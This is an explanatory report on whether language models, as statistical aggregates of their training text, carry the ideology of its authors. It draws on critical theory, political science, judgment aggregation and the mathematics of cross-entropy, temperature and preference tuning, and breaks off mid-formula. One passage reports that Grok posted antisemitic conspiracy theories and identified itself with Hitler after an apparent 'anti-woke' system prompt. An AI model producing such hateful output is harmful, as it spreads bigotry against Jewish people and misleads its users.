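# Whether a language model, as the statistical average of its training text, carries the ideology of the people who wrote it

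## What does it mean to call a language model the average of its authors?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The predictions are based on patterns in an enormous collection of writing by millions of people. Some critics conclude that the output is an average of those authors, and that this average carries the ideology of whichever group dominates the writing. If they are right, a chatbot can decline to give a political opinion and still be political in everything else it writes, including condolence letters and news summaries.

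Whether they are right depends partly on how a model is made, because people other than the writers of its training text also shape it.

### From a heap of text to a chatbot

Developers first assemble a corpus, the collection of text used to train the model. Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar at New York University and a central figure in this debate, estimated in 2025 that the largest models learn from 6 to 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). In a broadcast interview, Write On! Radio's *Leif Weatherby* (2025), he described this as more or less the whole written human record plus "an enormous amount of junk from the Internet". The text includes Wikipedia, Reddit and Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages.

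Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program compares this prediction with the token the human author used, then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the same token would get a slightly higher probability next time. It repeats this across the whole corpus. Deontologistics' *Computation and its Connotations*, a long review of Weatherby's work, gives the example of "Beware of the", where the next word is probably "dog" and possibly "step". Grammar, facts, clichés, genre conventions and prejudices all help predict the next token, and the procedure doesn't distinguish between them.

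The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not yet chat. In 2019 OpenAI demonstrated this with GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, by giving it an opening about scientists finding unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in the right genre, a science news report with quotations from the scientists, but mistakenly gave the unicorns four horns. Weatherby told Write On! Radio that this was when he began to pay attention.

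Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on sample requests paired with suitable replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions. In preference tuning, people (or other models standing in for them) compare alternative replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. Some companies add a stage between the base model's initial training and post-training. The newsletter Robots for the Rest of Us defines this "mid-training" as the phase in which trainers concentrate on particular skills and practices, and cites Claude's "constitution", a document of about 25,000 words, as an example.

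The system prompt comes last. It is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. It doesn't change the model itself, but it can change the answers drastically. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic conspiracy theories and identified itself with Hitler. Weatherby's best guess was that xAI had added a system prompt to make Grok "anti-woke" and had also trained it on a set of responses that users then flooded, though he stressed that the company had not fully explained the incident.

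Even if pretraining averaged millions of authors, later training stages add the influence of a company's staff, hired raters and policy documents, and the staff and raters are not a representative sample of the public.

In this report, a stance is support for or opposition to a stated policy, in a document or in a model's answers. A slant is a consistent tendency for stances or arguments to favour one political side. One answer in favour of rent control is a stance, while a slant requires many answers that favour the same side.

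### Mean images and ideology machines

The artist and writer Hito Steyerl made a well-known version of the "average" part of the claim, about images rather than text. Her essay *Mean Images* (2023) argues that machine-made images "converge around the average, the median" and "represent the norm by signalling the mean". Photographs of her appear in LAION-5B, the collection of 5.8 billion captioned images on which the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained. For her main example, she asked Stable Diffusion for "an image of hito steyerl" and got an unflattering portrait, which she took as an approximation of how society sees her "through a filter of average internet garbage". She also plays on the other senses of "mean", such as shabby, stingy and nasty.

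Steyerl connects the portrait to Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician and eugenicist who superimposed photographs of faces to produce "types" such as the criminal or the tubercular. Galton's composites were literally averages. Stable Diffusion does not superimpose photographs, so the comparison is suggestive but proves little about how the model works. Steyerl also writes that the images drift toward "extreme and unattainable outliers", such as anorexic bodies, which an average should not do. One possible explanation is that unusually thin bodies are far more common in published pictures than in the population, so an average of published pictures would look nothing like an average of people. Steyerl's question, "Whose mean?", fits this explanation.

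Her essay discusses text mostly by analogy, using the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT's output as a blurry compressed image of the web. But her point about labour applies directly to chatbots. She argues that automation depends on the "averaged microjudgments" of badly paid workers, among them the Kenyans who labelled examples of violence and hate speech for a filter that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. This is a second averaging, over a different and much smaller group of people, and it happens after the training text has been written.

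Steyerl also doesn't think a fairer average would fix much. An effort to make face recognition work better on non-white faces used Microsoft's celebrity photographs, including hers. The work then attracted SenseTime, a firm whose surveillance software Chinese authorities had used to track Uighurs. Her criticism is about who owns the technology, and it can be true whether or not the images are averages of anything.

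Weatherby argues in his Jacobin article *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* (2023) that ChatGPT and similar systems "bring ideology to the surface, and they do it quantitatively". He opens with a statement that an office at Vanderbilt University issued after a shooting at Michigan State University. The office wrote of "promoting a culture of inclusivity on our campus" and, in a footnote, credited ChatGPT with the first draft. It apologised the next day. Weatherby found only the footnote remarkable, because the rest was boilerplate of a kind that university offices write by hand all the time.

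Weatherby builds a theory on this in *Language Machines* (2025). He starts from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its meaning from its differences from other words in the system. Weatherby sees a language model as a working version of that idea, because it is trained only on relations between tokens. He then describes a scale from poetry, the search for unusual combinations of words, to ideology, the combinations that come most easily because everyone has used them before. For example, "vaxx" turns up with "sheeple", "masking" and "research". A model produces such familiar combinations by default, so Weatherby thinks its output can be used to map them.

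Farrell (2025), in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, quotes Weatherby's most concrete case. Weatherby found that a model summarised *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a famous work of critical theory, fairly accurately. When he asked about a colleague's much less famous book on critical theory and mathematics, the model repeatedly output the claim that mathematics is "socially constructed", which is not the colleague's view. Weatherby suspects that scholars who do hold this view, and far-right authors who attack "cultural Marxism" for holding it, had paired those words often enough to outweigh the book itself. This explanation is clever but untested. Weatherby calls it a guess, Farrell calls it "necessarily somewhat speculative", and confirming it would require searching the corpus for the phrase. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*,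 observes that Weatherby's book makes its main argument in five chapters on language and computation, and that the last chapter and conclusion only touch on ideology as one of its implications.

Weatherby's argument does not require the model to be an average, and some of his remarks suggest that it isn't one. In an interview with Robin Manley (2025), he described a model as a compressed mass of text from which the user draws samples. He warned that it is "not the total distribution" of language, and suspected that it heavily favours the present and whatever circulates most online. REINCANTAMENTO's *Drop #51. Poetics is All You Need*, another review of the book, argues that the patterns belong to the particular community whose writing fills the corpus, such as English-language web users of a certain period. Weatherby's claim that models reveal "our ideology" therefore depends heavily on whom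 "our" includes.

Revealing an ideology is also different from strengthening it. Weatherby told Write On! Radio that a sociologist should greet a model's embarrassing word associations with "jackpot", because they make shared beliefs measurable. Jacobin's *The Silicon-Tongued Devil* (2024) goes further and says that ChatGPT's texts "reinforce the basic assumptions of our culture". Barnes, a retired CIA officer, goes further still in the review *Language Machines* (2026), claiming that every output reinforces some narratives and suppresses others. This is a claim about effects on readers, so evidence about the text a model produces cannot establish it.

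### Three rival readings

Many researchers and commentators think that models lean left because of who writes the corpus or who builds the model. *How Chatbots became Political* relies on the work of David Rozado, a researcher who gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 models and found them mostly left of centre. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, found that ChatGPT's values differ from the average American's, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the model averages the American public. There is less agreement on the causes. City Journal's *The Cadre in the Code* suggests that the makers are responsible, as does the title of Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative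 or liberal?*, conclude that bias can come from the training data and from the filtering that follows.

A second reading is that the test scores are accurate but don't show bias. Political questionnaires mix values with matters of fact, and on some factual questions the evidence favours one party's position. A model that correctly answers that human activity is warming the climate may score as left-leaning in the United States, whatever the politics of the people who trained it. This can only explain answers to factual questions, not to questions of value such as whether taxes should be higher.

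A language model may instead hold no views and only continue text. Deontologistics compares a simple classifier to a parrot that squawks "That's red!" at red objects. The parrot asserts nothing, because it has no idea that red things are coloured or that they are not green. The same review allows that newer models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, have moved some way beyond this. Normal Tech's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* raises the more practical concern that tests of a model's "opinions" may not measure opinions. Weatherby could accept much of this, since he thinks models are ideological but not conscious. Farrell, summarising him, writes that languages can have biases but cannot have goals. So a model without views could still carry an ideology, unless an ideology needs somebody to believe it.

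### Four claims in one

The slogan about the average of its authors contains at least four claims, and each could be true while another is false:

1. The corpus has a slant.
2. The model reproduces that slant.
3. The model's answers sit at a middle position.
4. The result deserves the name ideology.

Testing whether a corpus has a slant requires examining the corpus itself, not just the output of a program trained on it. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, gave the translation program DeepL matched German sentences about left and right. In the English, the left's freedom of the general public "takes precedence", while the right's individual freedom "is prioritised". Sharkey thinks only the second phrase implies that people are pushing for something, and concludes that the human translations behind DeepL must lean slightly left. A few near-synonyms are weak evidence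 for that, and the conclusion assumes without proof that the program reproduces its corpus.

To show that a model reproduces its authors' slant, a researcher has to measure the documents and the model separately and compare them, preferably before post-training as well as after. Otherwise the researcher will mistake a slant that the raters introduced for one that the authors had. Sharkey in principle distinguishes the "mass ideology" of the training data from the "elite ideology" that owners and developers impose later.

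"Average" can also mean the middle position, which depends on the population being measured. Suppose that two thirds of the documents on some policy support it, while the public is evenly split. A model that matched the documents would support the policy two thirds of the time, and so would favor it more than the public does. A model that always gave the most common answer would support it every time, making it more one-sided than both the documents and the public. Neither model would be unfaithful to its corpus, but "average" is a poor description of the second.

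In the descriptive sense, an ideology is any connected set of political beliefs and concepts, good or bad. In the critical sense, it is a set of ideas that helps keep a social order in place by making it seem natural. This is close to what the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci meant by hegemony, a dominant group's outlook passing for common sense. Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026), in *A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right*, complain that computational research on language has measured ideology almost entirely on a left/right partisan axis, and so misses people's more specific ideologies about race, climate or gender. Measuring ideology this way can also miss whatever left and right have in common, which is where a critic in Gramsci's tradition would look first. A conservative may read "a culture of inclusivity" in the Vanderbilt statement as the left's vocabulary, while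 a Marxist may read it as an institution soothing its members in the language institutions always use. A test that scored the sentence as left-leaning would not show which reading was right.

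## Can a body of text hold an ideology that no single author holds?

Antoine Destutt de Tracy, who is usually credited with coining the word "ideology", used it to name a science of where ideas come from, which he hoped would help people replace superstition with reason. Eagleton (1994), in *Ideology*, describes how Napoleon then turned the word into an insult for intellectuals who interfered in politics. The word has since gained so many meanings that they may not share a single concept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025). A collection of text by strangers can easily have an ideology under some of these meanings, but under others the idea makes no sense.

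In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss sorted the meanings of "ideology" into three groups. In the descriptive sense, an ideology is any connected set of beliefs and concepts that a group holds. In the pejorative sense, those beliefs are also flawed, because they are false, they support an unjust arrangement, or people hold them for reasons they could not admit to themselves. In the positive sense, an ideology is an outlook that a group needs but has not yet created. The critical sense described earlier is pejorative.

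*Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) lists Geuss's theses about the Frankfurt School, a group of German Marxist philosophers. One is that they attacked ideology because it was "a form of delusion", not because it was nasty or immoral. By that standard, a racist insult from a chatbot is not enough to show ideology, but a polite paragraph about how housing markets work could be ideological if it made an arrangement that people could change look like a fact of nature.

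### Beliefs that go together

The American political scientist Philip Converse made the descriptive sense of ideology measurable in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). He defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes that constrain one another, which roughly means that knowing one helps predict the others. Suppose that half of all Americans oppose nationalising industries. A guess about a stranger's view will be right half the time. Now suppose that 90% of people who oppose expanding Social Security also oppose nationalisation. If the stranger opposes expanding Social Security, the guess will be right 90% of the time, so the two attitudes are tightly constrained.

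Logic explains little about which beliefs go together. Converse's example is the Shakers, an American sect whose members dressed plainly, gave up sex and withdrew from politics. They also prized labour-saving inventions and built a prototype of the washing machine, though a visitor who knew the Amish would expect them to distrust machines. Converse argued that most people pick up such combinations as ready-made packages, learning "what goes with what" much more often than why. He expected a very large majority of Americans to know that communists are atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would try to explain the connection. A language model learns which words appear together, so it is well suited to learning what goes with what. Weatherby's example of "vaxx" and "sheeple" is a small package of this kind.

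Converse also found that few people have much of an ideology. He sorted a 1956 national sample by how people talked about politics. Only 2.5% relied on an abstract scale such as liberal versus conservative, and another 9% mentioned one without relying on it much. The largest group, 42%, judged the parties by how they treated groups such as farmers or workers, and 22.5% mentioned no policy. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, but he insisted that private business should handle electric power and housing.

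Constraint was strongest among educated people who followed politics closely, and Converse estimated that only a fraction of 1% of the population commented on politics publicly. Such people write a large share of political books and newspaper articles, so a corpus heavy in these could contain more ideology, in his sense, than the public has. Social media have since let far more people write about politics, so the 1956 proportions can't be assumed to apply to a modern corpus.

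Rapoport (1978) objected that correlating answers across an electorate shows how consistent the electorate is but reveals little about how one person's attitudes depend on each other. The same limitation applies to correlating positions across documents. If articles that support gun control mostly come from websites that also support abortion rights, the collection has a pattern even if no single article mentions both. That pattern is arguably enough to attribute an ideology to the corpus.

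If a single model gives the same answer every time, there is no variation from which to calculate a correlation. Converse's second definition of constraint does not require one. Under it, attitudes also constrain each other if changing one would push a person to change others. A tester can try the equivalent by instructing a model to write as an opponent of welfare spending, then checking whether its stances on policing or immigration shift without further instruction.

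The British political theorist Michael Freeden analyses ideology through concepts instead of attitudes. *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, by Asghari and Biały, summarises his view that an ideology is a kind of mental map made of concepts, some more central than others, and that nobody can make sense of politics without one. Liberalism has freedom and progress near its centre, while conservatism has tradition and gradual change. People dispute what these concepts mean, and an ideology settles the dispute for those who use it. For example, one writer may link "freedom" to low taxes and another to free health care. Freeden's approach suits text well because the arrangement of concepts is visible in how people use the words.

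Asghari and Biały tested whether models can work with such maps. They described a world of sentient triangles, squares and pentagons in which shapes with fewer angles get onto the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses its number of angles. They asked seven models what would make this world just according to John Rawls or Robert Nozick. Rawls held that inequalities must benefit the worst off, while Nozick held that any distribution is just if it came about through fair acquisition and exchange. They graded the answers as they would student essays. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-preview did well on both philosophers. A smaller Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B, attributed Rawls's main principle to Nozick.

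The two researchers graded the answers themselves and used models from late 2024, but the best answers are hard to explain as copied phrases, since a web search found no earlier version of the scenario. These answers also make it harder to say that a model *has* an ideology, because the same model produced an egalitarian argument or a libertarian one depending on which name was in the question. If containing an ideology were enough to have it, a large model would have nearly all of them, and complaining about the dominant one would be pointless. The relevant evidence is which arrangement of concepts the model uses by default, when the user hasn't asked for any.

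### Majorities with no members

A corpus full of coherent authors may still not add up to anything coherent. Suppose it contains three authors with views on housing:

| Author | Cap rents (P) | Build public housing (Q) | Do both (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the authors want to cap rents and most want public housing, but most reject doing both. The majority positions in the bottom row are therefore inconsistent, even though each author's own views are consistent.

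Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces it partly to a paradox that the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described, which arises in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Roughly, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent collective view if it must accept any combination of consistent individual views, count everyone equally, and settle each proposition by the same rule, using only people's judgments on that proposition.

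A model need not treat each question separately. If it follows one author's pattern throughout a conversation, it will reproduce A, B or C, each of which is coherent. It will reproduce the bottom row if it gives the most common answer to each question in separate conversations.

The combined view can also be consistent and still belong to nobody. Suppose A supports rent caps and free buses, B supports free buses and higher pay for teachers, and C supports rent caps and higher pay for teachers. Each policy has two supporters out of three, so the majority programme contains all three policies, although every author opposes one of them. A body of text can therefore hold an ideology that no single author holds, in the thin sense that it can contain a set of majority stances that no single author shares in full.

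*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) gives a condition under which the contradiction disappears. The authors must be able to line up from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it stand on the other. If the number of authors is odd, the majority's views are then exactly those of the author in the middle. The housing authors cannot line up this way, because A would have to stand between B and C to fit the votes on each single policy, but at one end to fit the vote on doing both. The combined view of a corpus is therefore guaranteed to match some author's view if its authors can line up this way on all political questions, but may match no one's if they cannot.

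The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet ran into a similar problem in the 1830s when he combined the average bodily measurements of a population into an "average man", whom he treated as the representative type of a nation. The French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot objected in 1843 that such a man might be impossible. He pointed out that averaging the sides of several right-angled triangles generally doesn't produce a right-angled triangle. For example, triangles with sides of 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13 average out to 4, 8, 9, which isn't right-angled because 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81.

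Averaging each trait separately loses the relations between traits. Converse and Freeden both hold that an ideology consists largely of such relations, so a question-by-question average preserves an ideology poorly. This counts against the simplest version of the slogan that a model is the average of its authors. The average can still do harm, even if it matches no one. If a manufacturer cuts every coat to the average man's measurements, the coats will fit badly on everyone far from that average, whether or not any man has exactly those measurements.

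### Ruling ideas

Marx and Engels would have expected a corpus to favor the views of the dominant class. In manuscripts from 1846 they wrote that "the thoughts of the dominant class are in every epoch the dominant thoughts". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two later readings of this claim. In the neutral reading, each class has ideas that grow out of its situation. In the critical reading, the ruling class's ideas spread to the other classes and help keep them in their social position. Keane's *Ideology and Democracy* (2022) presents Marx as restricting the word "ideology" to dominant ideas that make a social order look natural.

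Marx was originally criticizing a narrower group, the philosophers, lawyers, journalists and others who produce ideas for a living. He thought their work tends to make them believe that ideas run society. Such people wrote much of any large corpus. If Marx was right about them, a model trained on their writing might overrate what argument and good intentions can achieve, whatever its views on taxes or immigration. An ordinary political questionnaire probably wouldn't detect this.

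Antonio Gramsci, who led the Italian Communist Party until Mussolini imprisoned him in 1926, wanted to know why Russia's revolution had succeeded while Italy's labour movement had given way to fascism. His answer, as Zuckerman (2025) summarises it in *Gramsci's Nightmare*, was that schools, newspapers and the church had made capitalism and inequality seem like common sense, so revolutionaries had to win a slow fight over culture as well as seize the state. Gramsci called this kind of rule hegemony. He did not always use the term critically, since he wanted a socialist coalition to achieve hegemony too.

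Gramsci also studied the contradictory elements in popular culture, so his theory is easier to apply to an aggregate than Converse's. The contradiction in the housing table is evidence against a tightly constrained belief system, but what Gramsci called common sense can contain many contradictions and still lead people to accept the existing social order.

The French philosopher Louis Althusser held that ideology exists in institutions and their rituals, which address people as particular kinds of person, such as a pupil, a believer or a citizen with duties. He thought it was a mistake to look for ideology in beliefs. He also thought every society needs ideology, and he didn't use the word as an insult. On this view, a model's answers to political questions would reveal little. A researcher would learn more by watching a benefits office that uses a chatbot, to see whether the chatbot addresses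 the people who write in as citizens with rights or as suspects who must prove their need.

The weakest part of this tradition is the claim that oppressed people believe what their rulers want them to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the main evidence for this claim is the absence of open revolt, which is what the claim is supposed to explain. People may instead judge revolt too dangerous. Oppressed groups have also repeatedly reversed official values ("the last shall be first") or used them to make demands on their rulers. A corpus that includes the Bible and a few centuries of pamphlets contains those reversals as well as the official doctrine. Anyone who claims that a model passes on only the doctrine has to show that training or later adjustment favoured it.

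### Zuckerman's historic bloc

Zuckerman, an American media scholar, thinks that language models favour the outlook of the people who wrote their training text, who are disproportionately Wikipedians, bloggers, journalists and academics from rich Western countries. He counts himself among them, since his blog ranks 42,458th among the sources of one widely used web corpus, a position he finds uncomfortably high. He calls these writers and their outlook a "historic bloc", Gramsci's term for a coalition that leads a society, and says that training has put the bloc into code.

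He argues that this code is difficult to modify, even for a technology billionaire with a political motive, and cites Elon Musk's trouble with Grok as evidence. He assumes that Musk's engineers have tried every subtler method of making the chatbot less "woke", and infers from their crude system prompts that those methods failed.

He also expects the original writers' outlook to become more entrenched each time models fill the web with text and developers train new models on it. Moderation could make this worse. If a filter handles Burmese badly and removes harmless posts, those posts never reach the next corpus. Where a model lacks knowledge, its output tends to hide the gap. A Kashmiri colleague of his asks ChatGPT for story openings and gets good ones for London and Paris, but for Srinagar he gets generic details of a poor country that would convince only an outsider.

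The feedback loop is the most valuable part of the argument. Many theorists say that an ideology exists because it serves the powerful, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this claim is incomplete without a mechanism that makes useful ideas survive and others fade. Zuckerman proposes such a mechanism but doesn't measure it. Whether readers absorb any of these ideas is a separate question.

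The idea of a "bloc" is harder to defend. Zuckerman says that the values in today's models are closer to his own than to Musk's. If the richest man in the world has to struggle to change the values his own chatbot expresses, those values are not straightforwardly the ruling class's. A Gramscian could answer that Musk and the bloggers disagree about gender and immigration but share deeper assumptions about property, growth or the place of the West. That may be true, but then a researcher should test for those assumptions, and Musk's disagreements with Grok's output are weak evidence about them.

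Zuckerman's proposed remedy is an ideology in Geuss's positive sense. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, got 2,500 people to record 300 hours of spoken Māori in ten days and used the recordings to build a transcription system. Zuckerman hopes communities like this will go on to build language models around their own knowledge and values. Such a model would still have a slant, but the community, unlike the bloggers, would have chosen it and could answer for it.

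### Can something that believes nothing be ideological?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think it is a mistake to treat models as agents at all. They compare models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarizes a huge amount of information about who makes and wants what in a single number, losing most of the detail. A model condenses human writing in a similar way. On this account, someone who uses a chatbot to draft a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. People form new beliefs and values, which the technology stores, rearranges and transmits. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, describes models as more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds.

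The comparison fits less well than it did in early 2025, because models now carry out long tasks with little supervision. But it doesn't depend on models being stupid, and it makes clearer an objection to the idea of an ideological model, which is that only agents have beliefs. Someone who believes that rent control works will act on that belief, defend it and perhaps drop it when the evidence changes. A library that owns 40 books in favour of rent control doesn't believe anything about rents. Some philosophers would consider this objection decisive. Jon Elster, for example, restricted ideology to beliefs and values that individuals consciously hold, so on his definition neither a corpus nor a library can have one, and a model could only if it had conscious beliefs.

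The usual reply is that people call many things ideological that can't think or hold beliefs, and with good reason. A nineteenth-century law code that gave a husband control of his wife's property embodied a contested view of marriage, and a judge had to apply it even if he privately thought it absurd. A school textbook can describe a colony as empty land even if a committee wrote it by compromise and every member disliked the result.

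Farrell and colleagues accept the point themselves when they write that the categories of markets and bureaucracies "often embed oppressive assumptions". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 follow-up, gives an example from the historian William Cronon. Traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. The grading scheme contained no opinions, but it moved money from farmers to the owners of the grain elevators, who could mix good grain with poor until the blend barely qualified for a better-paid grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the grades looked purely technical.

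However, a law code is ideological only because legislators wrote it and courts enforce it, and a textbook has an ideological effect only when it is taught. If a model is ideological in the same way, its ideology comes from the people who write its training text, build it and use it, so studying the model alone will not be enough to understand that ideology.

A model, unlike a code, also has no fixed text. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes hypothetical "ideological oracles", models that officials consult to apply a doctrine to cases its drafters never considered. An official might, for example, ask how a Chinese economic strategy applies to making ball bearings. A printed code cannot answer such questions, but an oracle might give officials different rulings depending on how they phrase them. Before calling a model's output ideological, a tester has to find something in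 it that stays the same when the question is reworded.

### What a model would have to do

Each sense of the word sets a different test:

| Sense | What the model must do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Connected attitudes (Converse) | Shift its stances on related issues when a prompt changes its stance on one | Stances that move independently |
| Arranged concepts (Freeden) | Use words such as "freedom" and "fairness" in one stable arrangement when nobody has asked for a viewpoint | An arrangement that changes with each user's wording |
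| Ruling ideas (Marx and Engels) | Favour the dominant class's ideas over rival ideas in the same corpus, in a way that serves that class | Rival ideas that appear as readily |
| Hegemony (Gramsci) | Present a disputed social order as common sense, and help win people's consent to it | Readers who notice and reject the assumption, or whose views don't change |
| Practice (Althusser) | Play a part in institutional routines that assign people roles | No effect on how institutions address people |
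| Delusion (Geuss's pejorative sense) | Output claims that are false, or that make changeable arrangements look inevitable, because of a social bias in its sources | Accurate claims, or errors with no social pattern |
| Chosen outlook (Geuss's positive sense) | Express an outlook that a group deliberately built it to express | A slant that nobody intended |

None of these tests requires a model to believe anything. Attributing a result to the people who wrote the corpus also requires comparing the model with their documents. Left/right questionnaires are relevant mainly to the first row, and only if the testers check how the answers relate to one another, which a total score alone can't show.

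## Is a language model an average of its training text?

Pretraining teaches a language model how often each possible continuation follows a given stretch of text. Where authors disagree, the model ends up with a probability for each side, whereas Quetelet combined many measurements into one average man. The model's probabilities form a conditional distribution, meaning that they depend on the text so far. A chatbot can still give bland or one-sided answers, but that depends largely on how its developer and users turn these probabilities into answers.

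### Why training reproduces frequencies

Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages that begin "On rent control, the council should vote". In 64 of them the next word is "yes", and in 36 it is "no". For each passage, the training program calculates a penalty from the probability that the model gave to the author's actual word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is zero for a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If q is the model's probability for "yes", the average penalty over the 100 passages is:

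loss = −[0.64 × ln(q) + 0.36 × ln(1 − q)]

This quantity, the cross-entropy, is 0.693 at q = 0.5. At q = 0.9 it is worse, 0.896, because each of the 36 "no" passages now adds a large penalty. The lowest possible value is 0.653, at q = 0.64, the frequency in the data.

The program raises the model's internal score for "yes" by an amount proportional to 1 − q after each "yes" passage, and lowers it by an amount proportional to q after each "no" passage. These adjustments cancel out when 64 × (1 − q) = 36 × q, which again gives q = 0.64.

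The same holds for any number of possible next words. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) splits the loss into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The entropy measures how unpredictable the writing is, and no model can reduce it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Real models don't reach zero. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) attributes this to limits on the data, on the training procedure and on what a model of a given design can represent.

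Indirect evidence suggests that base models come fairly close to matching their training text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to the same question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They compared the size of the largest group with how often its answer was correct. When base models gave short answers, the two roughly agreed, so answers that made up 70% of the samples were right about 70% of the time. They argue that training would already have removed any simple mismatch, because correcting it would be an easy way to lower the loss. The agreement disappeared after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning. The questions had correct answers, so the result doesn't establish that base models also match the split of opinion on rent control.

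### One hundred passages, three averages

Now suppose that 100 passages take positions on a tax, and that a reader places each one on a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right):

| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 40 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |

The mean is −0.1, slightly left of centre. The median is 0, the centre. The mode, or most common position, is −2. People use "average" for all three, so someone who calls a model the average of these passages could be predicting a slightly left-leaning model, a centrist one or a far-left one.

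The penalty used in training determines which of these a forecasting program learns to produce. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) explains that a forecaster does best to report the mean if scored by squared error, and the median if scored by absolute error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reports that squared error is the most popular penalty among academic forecasters. This may be why people expect statistical programs to produce means. A program that learned to name one position under squared error would answer −0.1, a position that none of the 100 passages takes.

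Cross-entropy scores a whole set of probabilities and "has no notion of the underlying geometry", according to *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026). If each position were a single token, −2 and +2 would be different outcomes, but no further apart than −2 and −1. Cross-entropy would not reward a model for predicting a compromise between −2 and +2.

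A faithful sampler, meaning a model that draws its answers in the same proportions as the corpus, would therefore answer −2 40% of the time, +2 30% of the time and 0 10% of the time. Two people who asked it the same question would get answers from opposite sides about 40% of the time. Its mean answer would still be −0.1, so a researcher who averaged thousands of answers would report a near-centrist model, even though 70% of the answers came from the extremes.

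Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, proved a limit on how much variety a well-trained model can lose. They measure sameness by the chance that two independent answers match, which is 0.285 for the 100 passages. The model's figure can differ from this by at most the square root of the KL divergence. If the divergence were 0.01, for example, the model's figure would be between 0.185 and 0.385, whereas a model that always gave the same answer would score 1. Cross-entropy training therefore doesn't inevitably make a model's answers the same. As the researchers trained four small models on more survey answers, the variety of the models' answers moved closer to that of the survey respondents.

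### From 64% to 100%

Most chatbots do not sample faithfully from the model's probabilities, partly because developers sharpen them, often by lowering a setting called the temperature. As it generates text, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the program squares each probability, so 0.64 and 0.36 become 0.4096 and 0.1296, which rescale to about 76% and 24%. As the temperature approaches zero, the split approaches 100 to 0, which is the same as always choosing the most likely answer. The minority view then disappears from the output, though it remains in the model's original probabilities.

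For the tax passages, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the far-left share from 40% to 56% and the far-right share from 30% to 32%. The three positions between them fall from 30% to 12% in total, and the mean moves from −0.1 to −0.4. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the far-left position, so the mean is −2. The corpus had 45 passages on each side of the centre, so lowering the temperature alone can make a model always take one side even when its training text is evenly divided.

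These calculations treat each position as a single token. Real answers have many tokens, and people can word the same stance in many ways. Suppose that the 64% who favour rent control use four different opening words, each with a probability of 16%, while the 36% who oppose it all start with the same phrase. The opponents' opening is then the most likely one, so a model that always chooses the most likely opening gives the minority view every time. Even at a temperature of 0.5, the opponents' share rises to 56%. Sharpening favours the side with the more standard phrasing, which fits Weatherby's idea of ideology as the word combinations that come most easily.

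Preference tuning changes the model itself. In a common version, the developer trains a second program to predict which replies raters will prefer and to give each reply a numerical reward. Further training then raises the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a number, β (beta), that the developer chooses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result:

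new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

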